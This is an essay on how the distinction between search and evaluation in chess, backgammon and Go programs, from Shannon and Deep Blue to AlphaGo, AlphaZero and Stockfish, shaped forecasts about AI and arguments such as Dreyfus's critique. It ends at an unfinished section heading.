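# From Deep Blue to AlphaZero: how the distinction between search and evaluation shaped predictions about AI

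## How game programs divide the work between search and evaluation

A program that plays chess, Go or backgammon can choose its move by search or by evaluation. Search generates possible continuations and compares where they lead. Evaluation scores a position or a move directly, without playing out what follows. Nearly every strong chess program has used both. Since the 1950s, people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have also used the distinction to forecast what machines would do next, or to argue that some success did not really count. They did this first with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They did it later with Go and with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017, and they now do it with language models, the systems behind chatbots.

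### The game tree and minimax

A game tree for chess starts from one position and has a branch for each legal move. Each branch leads to a new position, which branches in the same way. The positions where the branching stops are called leaves. One move by one player is called a ply, a term that *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces to the checkers programmer Arthur Samuel.

A program that could search the whole game tree would need no evaluation, because it could follow every line to checkmate or a draw and work backwards to choose its move. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this is impractical. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond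 would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

A program with an exact evaluation would need almost no search. Shannon's example is Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. A machine that applies this rule has to look only one move ahead. Westinghouse built one for the New York World's Fair.

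Chess has no such rule, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find one. In practice, a program searches part of the way and then gives a rough score to the positions where it stops. Shannon's illustrative formula adds up material at the usual values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. Each term is the difference between White's count and Black's. If White is a knight up but has two doubled pawns and five fewer legal moves, the position scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +1.5 for White. This evaluation is handwritten because a person chose what to count, and in this case a person also guessed the weights.

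The program then uses the scores at the leaves to choose the first move. It follows a rule called minimax, which van den Herik (2018), in *Computer chess*, traces to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will answer with the reply that makes the score lowest. Shannon drew a tree with three moves for White and three replies to each, in which Black's best replies leave White's moves with scores of +1, −7 and −6. The table below keeps those three scores; the other six are arbitrary.

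| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | −2 | 0 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

White plays A. The highest score, +5, is under C, but Black would answer C with a move that leads to a lower score. In a deeper tree, the program works back to the root in the same way, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

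### Alpha-beta pruning and the arithmetic of branching

The program doesn't need to score all nine positions to find the right move. Row A shows that White can get at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B is worth −7 at most, and the program can drop it without looking at the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6 and rules it out. The program can therefore choose A after scoring six positions.

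This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that the player to move at the root can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold that player to. A line that scores outside this range cannot change the decision. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published a simple version in 1958. Samuel had been using the idea since the late 1940s but, according to van den Herik, thought it too obvious to write up. Programmers treated it as a rule of thumb until 1975, when Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that it always gives the same value as full minimax.

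How much work alpha-beta pruning saves depends on the order in which the program searches the moves. If it takes the rows in the order B, C, A, it has to score all nine positions. It saves the most when it searches the best move first at every position. In that case, for a tree with W moves at each position and a depth of D plies, Marsland gives Knuth and Moore's minimum as W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 leaves, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. The tree above has W = 3 and D = 2, so the minimum is five.

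W is the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position. It is about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go, so the number of positions to search grows much faster with depth in Go.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 35 | 250 |
| Positions four plies ahead | 1,500,625 | 3,906,250,000 |
| The same with perfect pruning | 2,449 | 124,999 |

Perfect pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can search in a given time. With the best possible move order, eight plies of chess come to about 3 million leaves, only twice as many as four plies without pruning. Programmers have reported trees within 50% of the minimum size, so programs can come close to this in practice. Pruning makes deep search practical in chess but helps much less in Go, where eight plies still require 7.8 billion leaves in the best case. The success of these methods in chess therefore gave little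 reason to expect quick success in Go without something other than faster search.

### Full-width and selective programs

Shannon used "Type A" for a program that follows every legal move to a fixed depth, and he expected it to play badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at an optimistic one microsecond per position. Deep Blue, which averaged 200 million positions a second, would need five seconds. A Type A program would also sometimes stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it examines is White's queen taking Black's queen, it scores White as a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move.

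Shannon's Type B program repairs both faults. It follows forcing lines until the position has settled, and it screens each move so that it can skip pointless ones. Shannon modelled this approach on human masters. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud over positions, and in the experiment that Shannon reproduces, the player considered 16 variations and 44 positions in total. But Shannon wrote that because a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising things, it should calculate more brutally than people do, with some help from selection.

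Quiescence search became standard in chess programs. At the edge of the tree, the program plays out captures and similar moves before it scores the position. The search still has to stop somewhere, though. Marsland describes a position in which a program searching eight plies ahead might give up four pawns, one after another, to block an attack on its queen, and score the result as if the queen were safe. The sacrifices would only push the loss of the queen past the end of the search. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

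Selection proved harder, because a screening test can throw out the winning move. In 1966 and 1967 a Type B program from Stanford, which used a plausible-move generator, played four games by telegraph against a Type A program from a physics institute in Moscow. According to van den Herik, Moscow won two and the other two counted as draws. Four games are a small sample, but the later trend also favored Type A. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page says Type B remained the more popular design until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A stronger. By 1986 Marsland was advising programmers to avoid most methods that discard moves unexamined.

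However, pure examples of either type are rare. According to Marsland, every chess program of the 1980s examined all moves for the first few plies and only some moves at greater depths. "Brute-force search" in practice means examining nearly every move to some depth and relying on speed more than on picking promising lines. Shannon used the phrase in 1950 as a criticism that applied even to Type B programs. He thought a program that recognised typical positions, as masters do, might be far more efficient if anyone could specify the patterns.

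### Two questions that commentators merge

Whether a program's evaluation is handwritten or learned is a separate question from how much the program searches. A learned evaluation is a scoring function, today usually a neural network, trained on data or on games the program plays against itself (self-play). The idea is nearly as old as handwritten evaluation. Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the weights in his formula according to the results of games, though he thought the known methods impractical. Samuel's checkers program was learning its weights by 1959.

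Backgammon provided the first striking case of a program that did well with a learned evaluation and hardly any search. Each turn begins with one of 21 possible dice combinations, and each combination allows about 20 legal moves, so the branching factor runs to several hundred per ply. Deep search was hopeless even on the fastest supercomputers, as Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had already trained one network on expert games. For TD-Gammon he let a network play both sides of each game, scoring every legal move and choosing the best, and corrected it after each ply by this rule:

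w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Here w is the network's weights and Y(t) is its estimate of the outcome at ply t. If the estimate at the next ply is higher, the rule nudges the weights so that earlier estimates would have been higher too. The constant α sets the size of the nudge, λ sets how quickly it fades for positions further back, and ∇Y(k) is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at ply k. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, and the rule uses no human judgement of any position.

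The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board matched Tesauro's earlier expert-trained program. When he added that program's handmade features to the input, the network surpassed every previous backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The later versions had both a two-ply search and far more training, so we can't tell from this record how much of the improvement came from search.

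An evaluation used to choose moves has to rank positions correctly, but its absolute values can be some way off. In Tesauro's results, TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level choices often depend on smaller differences. The program still chose well because the positions it compared in any one turn were nearly alike and its errors on them were nearly equal.

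The backgammon analyst Kit Woolsey wrote to Tesauro that he thought TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own. He called chess computers dumb machines that calculate quickly, and TD-Gammon a smart machine that learned from experience. But chess computers of the time differed from TD-Gammon both in searching deeply and in using evaluations written by people, and Woolsey's comparison doesn't show which difference made one machine seem smart and the other dumb. Tesauro described the contrast more carefully, as a choice between using computing power for deep search during the game and using it beforehand to train an evaluation.

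For a while the second choice seemed to suit only backgammon. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, called backgammon the one major success for automated learning in games and reported that neural networks had generally done less well in games without chance, such as chess and Go. Tesauro had suggested that this was because dice force a program into varied positions, while self-play in a game without chance can keep returning to a few familiar ones.

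Chess programs since then have tried most of the other combinations of search and evaluation. Deep Blue's engineers, according to their Hot Chips conference slides, set out to put every evaluation term from chess books onto a chip, and their machine averaged 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that Kasparov examined about two. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second with an evaluation learned from self-play, while its opponent, the open-source engine Stockfish, examined 70 million. Stockfish's developers have since switched to learned evaluation, removing the handwritten formula in version 16.1 in 2024. They kept the fast search, which now exceeds 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.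 *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that was trained to imitate Stockfish's scores and plays without search.

| Program | How much it searches | Where its evaluation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1995 version) | Two plies | Learned from self-play, with some handmade inputs |
| Deep Blue (1997) | About 200 million positions a second | Handwritten |
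| AlphaZero (2017) | About 80,000 positions a second | Learned from self-play |
| Stockfish (2026) | Over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware | Learned, from positions scored by another network |
| Search-free chess network (2024) | None; it scores each legal move once | Learned from Stockfish 16's scores |

Stockfish searches in the older way, like Deep Blue, but evaluates positions with a neural network, like AlphaZero. Deep Blue and AlphaZero differ in both search and evaluation, so anyone who compares only those two can credit either difference for AlphaZero's greater strength. That made "learning beat brute force" an easy summary, but it no longer fits well, because Stockfish is rated above Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program on AlphaZero's model. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the ratings of these two leading types of engine on 19 April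 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. On the Elo scale, that 208-point gap predicts that Stockfish will take about 77% of the points when they play each other.

### What a forecast can be about

Forecasters may predict when a game program will succeed, what method it will use, and what its success will show about intelligence. They can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

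In 1957, Simon made his best-known prediction, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. It took forty years. He didn't specify a method in this version of the prediction, so Deep Blue's design is evidence neither for nor against it.

Assessments of Shannon's preference for selective search have changed over time. In 1997 it looked mistaken. The computer scientist Monty Newborn told Peterson that faster computers played better, contrary to what many people had once argued. Twenty years later Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero's narrow, selective search as arguably more "human-like", and credited the approach to Shannon. But selection worked because of a trained network, which Shannon had not proposed, and by 2026 a fast alpha-beta searcher headed the rating list again.

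Shannon expected that once a machine played chess skilfully, people would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or narrow what they meant by "thinking". No rating or match result can settle that choice, because it depends on what people decide to count as thinking. In the summer after Deep Blue's victory, Patrick Wolff, a former US chess champion, said that some things that once took human intelligence can now be done in other ways, and that the interesting question is how many.

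## The view that faster search would be enough

People who thought faster search would be enough argued from measurable trends. Computers got faster every year, faster computers let chess programs look further ahead, and programs that looked further ahead won more games. If that continued, a machine would pass the best human players at a date one could estimate, and nobody would first have to find out how masters think. The argument worked well for chess, but the most famous early forecast, Simon's, came from a nearly opposite idea of how the machine would play.

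### Simon's forecast and the programs behind it

Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and Allen Newell wrote the address and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made three more predictions for the same ten years: a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

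Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) includes long extracts showing that speed hardly figured in Simon's reasoning. Simon separated well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, from ill-structured ones, which people handle with judgement and intuition. He said that researchers were finding out how people solve ill-structured problems, and that programmers could put the same heuristics (rules of thumb that find good answers without checking everything) into a computer. His best example was a program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw that discovered proofs of theorems. He warned that such successes were still very few. For chess, he claimed only that several computers knew the rudiments.

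Simon helped write two chess programs, NSS with Newell and Shaw in 1958 and later MATER with George Baylor. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, both modelled a highly selective, human-like search, while later machines used computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. The selective approach had some support from psychology. De Groot had found that the top players looked at no more possibilities than the players just below them. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a later study in which the psychologist Neil Charness followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. The player analysed positions no more extensively at the end than at the start, and had improved by learning more about chess. If that is how people get good, it makes sense to try giving a program the same knowledge.

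Chess knowledge was difficult to write down. One chess expert, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, recalled reading the articles about the NSS chess program and laughing at Simon's forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

### Why programmers gave up on selection

The program that changed most people's minds was Chess, which the students David Slate and Larry Atkin had been developing at Northwestern University since the late 1960s. Up to version 3.6 it was a Type B program, meaning it used a crude evaluation function to score the legal moves in each position and searched only the best few.

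A selective program must almost never drop the best move. Suppose its screening test keeps the best move 99% of the time. In about a third of 40-move games, it will drop the best move at least once. At 90%, it will avoid this mistake in less than 2% of games. These figures count only the choices at the root, while the program applies the same test throughout the tree.

Chess 3.6 was the reigning North American computer champion, but in passages that the Chess Programming Wiki reproduces, Slate and Atkin rated its play a low class C, the level of an ordinary tournament player, and expected its luck to run out. When they rewrote the program in 1973, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they admitted looked like the more primitive algorithm. The program no longer spent time deciding which moves were plausible, and this saving made up for much of the extra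 time that the wider search took. They also used iterative deepening, in which the program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the best move from the previous search. A table of positions already searched kept the program from repeating work when different move orders led to the same position. Alpha-beta pruning depends on good move ordering, so these methods brought full-width search closer to its theoretical minimum.

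The new program won the 1973 championship within months and the world title in 1977. These titles alone don't prove the point, since the selective version had won three in a row. Better evidence came when the programmers changed the computer and left the program much as it was. In *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, Frey recalls that Slate and Atkin rated Chess 4.5 at about 1800 early in 1976. That year, on a faster machine, it won all five of its games in the class B section of a tournament for human players. Hsu, who later designed Deep Blue's chips, also describes an improvement, but a larger one, from class C to victory over class A players.

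A second test came at the 1980 world championship in Linz, where Chaos, one of the last selective programs, tied with Belle, a full-width machine from Bell Laboratories. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland, in *Computer Chess and Search*, called the result perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

Full-width search mattered a great deal to forecasters because only with it could they hope to predict a program's future strength from future hardware. A selective program that discards the winning move at the first ply will miss it however fast the computer is, but a full-width program will find it once the computer is fast enough.

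### Rating points per ply

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle. By 1980 its special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson measured the value of searching deeper by having Belle play copies of itself that differed only in how far they looked ahead.

In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, from three plies up to eight. The three-ply version took 4 of the 20 points against the four-ply version, which took 5½ against the five-ply version. In the second, versions from four to nine plies all played each other, 20 games to a pairing and 300 games in total. Other programmers repeated the design with their own programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collects the results:

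| Published | Program | Deepest search | Average gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 8 plies | 246 Elo points | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 9 plies | 217 | 20 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 9 plies | 195 | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 9 plies | 232 | 16 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 9 plies | 228 | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 9 plies | 200 | 80 |

These figures agree with Newborn's rule, drawn from tournament results, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. With pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, or 2.46 doublings, so a ply should be worth about 246 points. One can then easily make a forecast by subtracting the best program's rating from the champion's and dividing by 100 to get the number of doublings needed to close the gap.

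In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Thompson* (2005), Thompson recalled that "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations" in the early 1980s had suggested a program would be world class at around 12 or 13 plies. He added that it might not win the title but would compete for it. Deep Blue's ordinary search reached about 12 plies in 1997.

The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would beat the world chess champion by the end of the decade. He later explained in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans were not improving, which implied that computers would overtake them in 1998. At 100 points per doubling of speed, a gain of 45 points a year requires speed to double about every 27 months, close to the pace at which hardware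 was improving. Deep Blue won in 1997, a year earlier than Kurzweil's trend implied. Simon, who had no trend to extrapolate, had been wrong by thirty years.

The straight line was too optimistic, though. Thompson put Belle at about 2300. Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were 1,250 times Belle's 160,000, or a little over ten doublings. At 100 points per doubling, Deep Blue should have played at more than 3300, against about 2900 for a world champion on the American rating scale, and taken about 92% of the points. It won by 3½ to 2½, or 58%. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but that score fits badly with a gap of 400 points. Kurzweil did better because his line ran through ratings that programs had already achieved, so it already included any slowdown.

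The Belle experiments could not have shown where the gains from deeper search would start to shrink, because 20 games per match were too few. Heinz gives the 95% range for a true scoring rate as w ± 1.96·√(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the observed rate and n the number of games. Five-ply Belle scored 14½ out of 20 against four-ply Belle, so w was 0.725 and the 95% range was 0.53 to 0.92, equivalent to an advantage of 20 to about 425 rating points. Heinz judged none of the published experiments statistically significant and estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

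He then ran such matches with the commercial program Fritz 6, playing 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the version that searched one ply deeper won less often and drew more often, while its loss rate stayed about the same. Extra depth kept helping, but by less with each added ply, and this time the result was statistically significant.

### How much of Deep Blue was brute force

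Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Two defeats changed his priorities. In 1984 the supercomputer program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a master of comparable strength who knew where computers went wrong. In 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two easily.

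Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed and set out to fit as much of it as possible onto the chip. More software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable, and changed some weights between games of the 1997 match.

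Deep Blue had 480 chess chips controlled by 30 ordinary processors. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies deeper, reaching about a million, and the chips did the last four plies and the quiescence search. The chips therefore handled more than 99% of the positions, but the processors controlled two thirds of the depth, where the programmers could make the search as selective as they liked without slowing the system down. They searched lines that looked forcing to a depth of about 40 plies.

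*Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, gives the team's fuller account. It credits the team's success partly to the evaluation, which had about 8,000 features, along with the search extensions and a database of grandmaster games. It also reports that searches longer than a minute during the match averaged 126 million positions a second, lower than the usual figure of 200 million.

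Deep Blue was a brute-force program in the sense that it examined nearly every continuation to about 12 plies. But it also searched selected lines up to 28 plies deeper and used chess knowledge. Even the simplest kind of selective search could help more than a large increase in speed. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions examined by two to four, while four more full plies multiply it by up to a thousand.

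Simon went further after the match. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996. Each extra ply multiplied its work by four or five, so doubling its speed between the matches had added at most half a ply, yet the grandmasters watching saw a different quality of play. Simon and Munakata attributed this to a large opening book, better scores for the final positions, and above all an ability to weigh the same features differently in different kinds of position, so that a bishop might count for more with one pawn structure than another.

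This suited a man who had argued for knowledge and selection since 1957, but the arithmetic is less decisive than it looks. At the Belle rate, half a ply would be worth about 100 rating points. Deep Blue lost 2–4 in 1996 and won 3½–2½ in 1997, a swing of about 180 points, so speed could explain more than half of the swing if the Belle rate still held at 12 plies. Heinz's results suggest that it didn't, but six-game matches are far too short to measure a swing of that size anyway.

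Hoekenga relates that in the second game Kasparov offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it as chess computers usually did, but the machine declined it and kept building its own attack. Hans Berliner, who had led the Hitech team, told Peterson that the machine "played as if it had some goals" and that something other than depth of search was almost certainly responsible. In the same article Berliner said the lesson of chess was that brute force is a practical way of doing things. The two views are consistent, because brute force had brought programs to the point where the remaining gaps in knowledge decided the games.

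Campbell made a similar point in an interview with The Verge, *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess* (2016). He said programs that examined as many positions as possible had easily beaten the early human-style ones, but this approach was not enough for the world championship. The team, he said, had to make the machine follow critical lines very deeply, as people do.

The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who wrote the other half of the 1997 article, had expected Kasparov to win easily. Afterwards he called the defeat inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007, because nobody could compete with machines that would later calculate a trillion possibilities a second. That is hard to dispute for chess, since better knowledge may have brought the defeat forward by a few years, but faster hardware would probably have led to it anyway.

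### Hsu's forecast for Go

Go was the obvious next test. In *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007), published in IEEE Spectrum, Hsu, by then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, wrote that a Go machine of world-champion level was possible within ten years, using the same method as Deep Blue, "brute force, basically". He knew that all the leading Go programmers belittled the idea, and compared them to the chess programmers who had clung to selective search until the late 1970s. Some people expected computers to take far longer to reach that level, or never to reach it.

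Hsu started with the size of the search tree. He put Go's branching factor at 200 or more, against 38 for chess, and counted on alpha-beta pruning to cut it to about its square root. He also proposed null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. The program imagines giving up its turn, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. If a shallower search shows that the program's position is still good, it stops analysing that line. This can go wrong in chess, where players may not pass and sometimes lose because they have to move, but Go allows passing. Used throughout the search, null-move pruning cuts the branching factor to roughly its square root again. Searching 12 plies of Go then takes about 200³, or 8 million, positions, compared with about 3 billion for 12 plies of chess with alpha-beta alone, so on these figures the size of the tree is no longer the main obstacle.

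Evaluation was harder, because a chess program can add up the pieces, but a Go program has to know which stones are alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture them. Hsu estimated that working this out for one group might take a search of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A board may have more than ten such groups, and the status of each can affect its neighbours, so in the worst case the search sizes multiply to a total that no possible computer could handle. He proposed storing the result of each local fight with a map of the points it depended on, and reusing the result until something changed on those points. With enough reuse, he thought it conceivable that evaluating a whole position would take no more than one such search.

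He then worked out where the necessary speed could come from. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, using 480 of them together would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of hardware progress would give 100 more. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Since each evaluation would require searching up to a million positions, that speedup would only just cover the top of his range, although his gut feeling was that a machine a hundred times slower might be enough.

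Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* soon objected to Hsu's treatment of evaluation, calling his understanding of the problem "shallow at best". It argued that deciding which stones are alive is about as hard as choosing a move, so a program can't assume that this takes a fixed amount of computation at the end of each line. It also argued that stored results would help less than Hsu hoped, because fights in Go affect each other in intricate ways and keeping track of which results still held would itself take a lot of time.

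The Numenware writer also thought Hsu was arguing with the wrong opponents, because few people still expected to solve Go by imitating human thought. The promising direction was Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by playing many games from it to the end and seeing who tends to win. Hsu seems to have known of them, since his article came with a sidebar asking whether Monte Carlo could work on Go. But the machine he planned didn't use them, and a program that plays to the end of the game doesn't have to work out separately which stones are alive.

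Nine years after Hsu's article, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Hsu had the date almost exactly right. But AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that had learned to judge moves and positions, and did not use full-width search to 12 plies. Campbell explained in the Verge interview that a middling chess player can write a usable chess evaluation in a few hours, but nobody could do the same for Go.

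How much credit Hsu deserves for the date is debatable. AlphaGo needed far more computing power than a Go programmer had in 2007, so hardware was perhaps a reasonable basis for predicting when someone would succeed, even though Hsu was wrong about how. The date may also have been luck, since his estimate for evaluating a single position ranged from a thousand to a million. His critic was right about the evaluation and partly right about the method, but never offered a date.

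What seems to me the real mistake is that Hsu carried over only part of what had worked in chess.

In 1999 he had written that knowledge came first and speed second. The 2007 article describes Deep Blue's evaluation as probably no better than a middling amateur's and attributes its success to evaluating 200 million positions a second. That is a fair account of chess, where a rough evaluation is good enough to search with, but in Go a rough evaluation was not enough.

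Campbell made the opposite error about chess. In 2016 he doubted that AlphaGo's approach would produce the best chess program, saying that search matters much more in chess and that there is "really no substitute" for it. AlphaZero beat Stockfish the following year.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

AI researchers have often called chess the *Drosophila* of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and easy to study. In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that choosing chess determined which questions AI researchers spent their time on, as choosing the fruit fly had for geneticists, without either group quite intending it. Chess gave researchers a clear measure of success and regular tournaments, and deep minimax search won those tournaments. Chess research in the 1970s therefore concentrated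 on searching deeper, and researchers learned less than they had hoped about how humans think.

The Northwestern program fits this account. Slate and Atkin had to prepare for a championship every year, and for several years they patched a program they disliked because they had no time to replace it. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes the same drift across the field, from seeking insight into the human mind to seeking the most power from hardware and software. Newborn saw the tournaments as a strength. He told Peterson they were "science at its best" because good ideas passed from one generation of programs to the next and bad ones died out.

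Both descriptions can be true, because a tournament tests which idea wins on the computers available at the time. Learned evaluation needed far more computing power than chess programmers had in the 1970s, so it would have lost then, however promising it was in the long term.

Ensmenger's argument is weaker as a claim about AI in general. In 1991, Marsland complained that AI researchers still did not readily accept that search depth could make up for missing knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chess had converted them to deep search. In 1997, Simon and Munakata noticed that IBM almost entirely avoided the term AI when discussing Deep Blue.

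Not everyone concluded from Deep Blue that the next step was more speed. Simon and Munakata wrote that people could not go on supplying a program's patterns by hand, and that building a system that learned from published games and its own analyses should be a high priority. They expected that, with enough knowledge, recognising familiar situations would gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main way to build strong systems. AlphaGo's networks first learned from the published games of human players.

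## The view that calculation could not replace judgement

Critics of the early chess forecasts thought that strong players first see which part of the board matters and only then calculate. They argued that a machine that could only calculate would fail once a game was too big to calculate through, and that nobody could program the first step because nobody could explain how players did it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument about chess in the 1960s, and others made it about Go after Deep Blue won.

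### Counting out and zeroing in

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a transcript that Simon had quoted as evidence that chess players search with the help of heuristics. A player, thinking aloud, notices that his opponent's rook is undefended and says there must be some way to take advantage of it. He then tries moves in his head and sees that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can check with the queen and win the rook.

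Dreyfus called the first half of this "zeroing in" and the second half, which is a form of search, "counting out". The player had found the interesting part of the board before he examined any continuation, and Dreyfus asked how. The player could hardly have checked every piece and its defenders in turn, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a player considers well under 100 positions per move. Dreyfus argued that players are dimly aware of the whole board at once, much as people are aware of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. He thought this awareness makes some areas look promising and others dangerous.

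Dreyfus thought it made no sense to reply that the player had searched unconsciously. If unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player should let it run until the best move comes to mind, and if it isn't, switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process would gain little. That is a fair objection, but a player could also have two different processes, a quick judgement that picks a few candidate moves and a slow calculation that checks them. A machine can work this way too, as AlphaGo eventually did.

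Dreyfus also argued that a chess program's definitions become circular as the programmer refines them. The program needs some definition of "danger", for example, but whether a piece is in danger depends not only on whether something attacks it but also on what defends it, whether the capture would expose the attacker to checkmate, and who is ahead. As the programmer refines the definition, it starts to refer to things like forced mates, which themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. The programmer can avoid this circularity only by accepting crude definitions, and at that point, Dreyfus wrote, the limits of a heuristic chess program become "a matter of principle".

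This is a strong argument against relying on evaluation alone, but search avoids much of the problem. Deep Blue didn't need a complete definition of danger, because it could play out the captures and check whether the piece survived.

### What masters see

Experiments on chess players supported Dreyfus's description of how they think. De Groot found that top players consider no more moves than those just below them. He also showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. According to Andy Matuschak's note *Chase and Simon*, masters could do this reliably and novices could not, but masters also failed when the pieces were placed at random. Masters did better on real positions because they recognise arrangements that occur in games, not because they have better memories in general.

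Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to identify the units of this recognition. They tested three players, ranging from novice to master, on de Groot's memory task and on copying a position that stayed in view. Long pauses in the first task and glances back at the board in the second showed where one remembered group of pieces, which they called a chunk, ended and the next began. On their account, a master can hold about as many chunks in mind as anyone else, but each chunk contains more pieces. Psychologists have usually estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

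Simon, who in 1957 had forecast a computer champion, helped to show in this study how much of a master's skill is recognition. He saw no conflict with his forecast, because a computer can store 50,000 patterns. Some psychologists doubted that chunks explain so much. They argued that recognising a group of a few pieces is unlikely to be enough for a player to choose a move, so search must still account for a good deal of a master's skill.

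By 1979 Dreyfus agreed that masters rely on remembered positions, but he didn't think a computer could use a library of them. In a passage that he kept in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he pointed out that moving one pawn by one square can change a position completely, while two positions can be alike even if no piece is on the same square in both. A program that counts matching squares will therefore compare the wrong things. To see the similarity, a player has to understand what is at stake in the positions. Dreyfus's example was "overextendedness". Pieces far up the board are well placed if White is attacking the enemy king, but may be overextended otherwise.

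The point about similarity explains why handwritten pattern libraries did poorly, but it rules out only the kinds of similarity that a programmer can define in advance. A neural network trained on enough positions can learn its own measure of similarity.

### What Dreyfus did and did not predict

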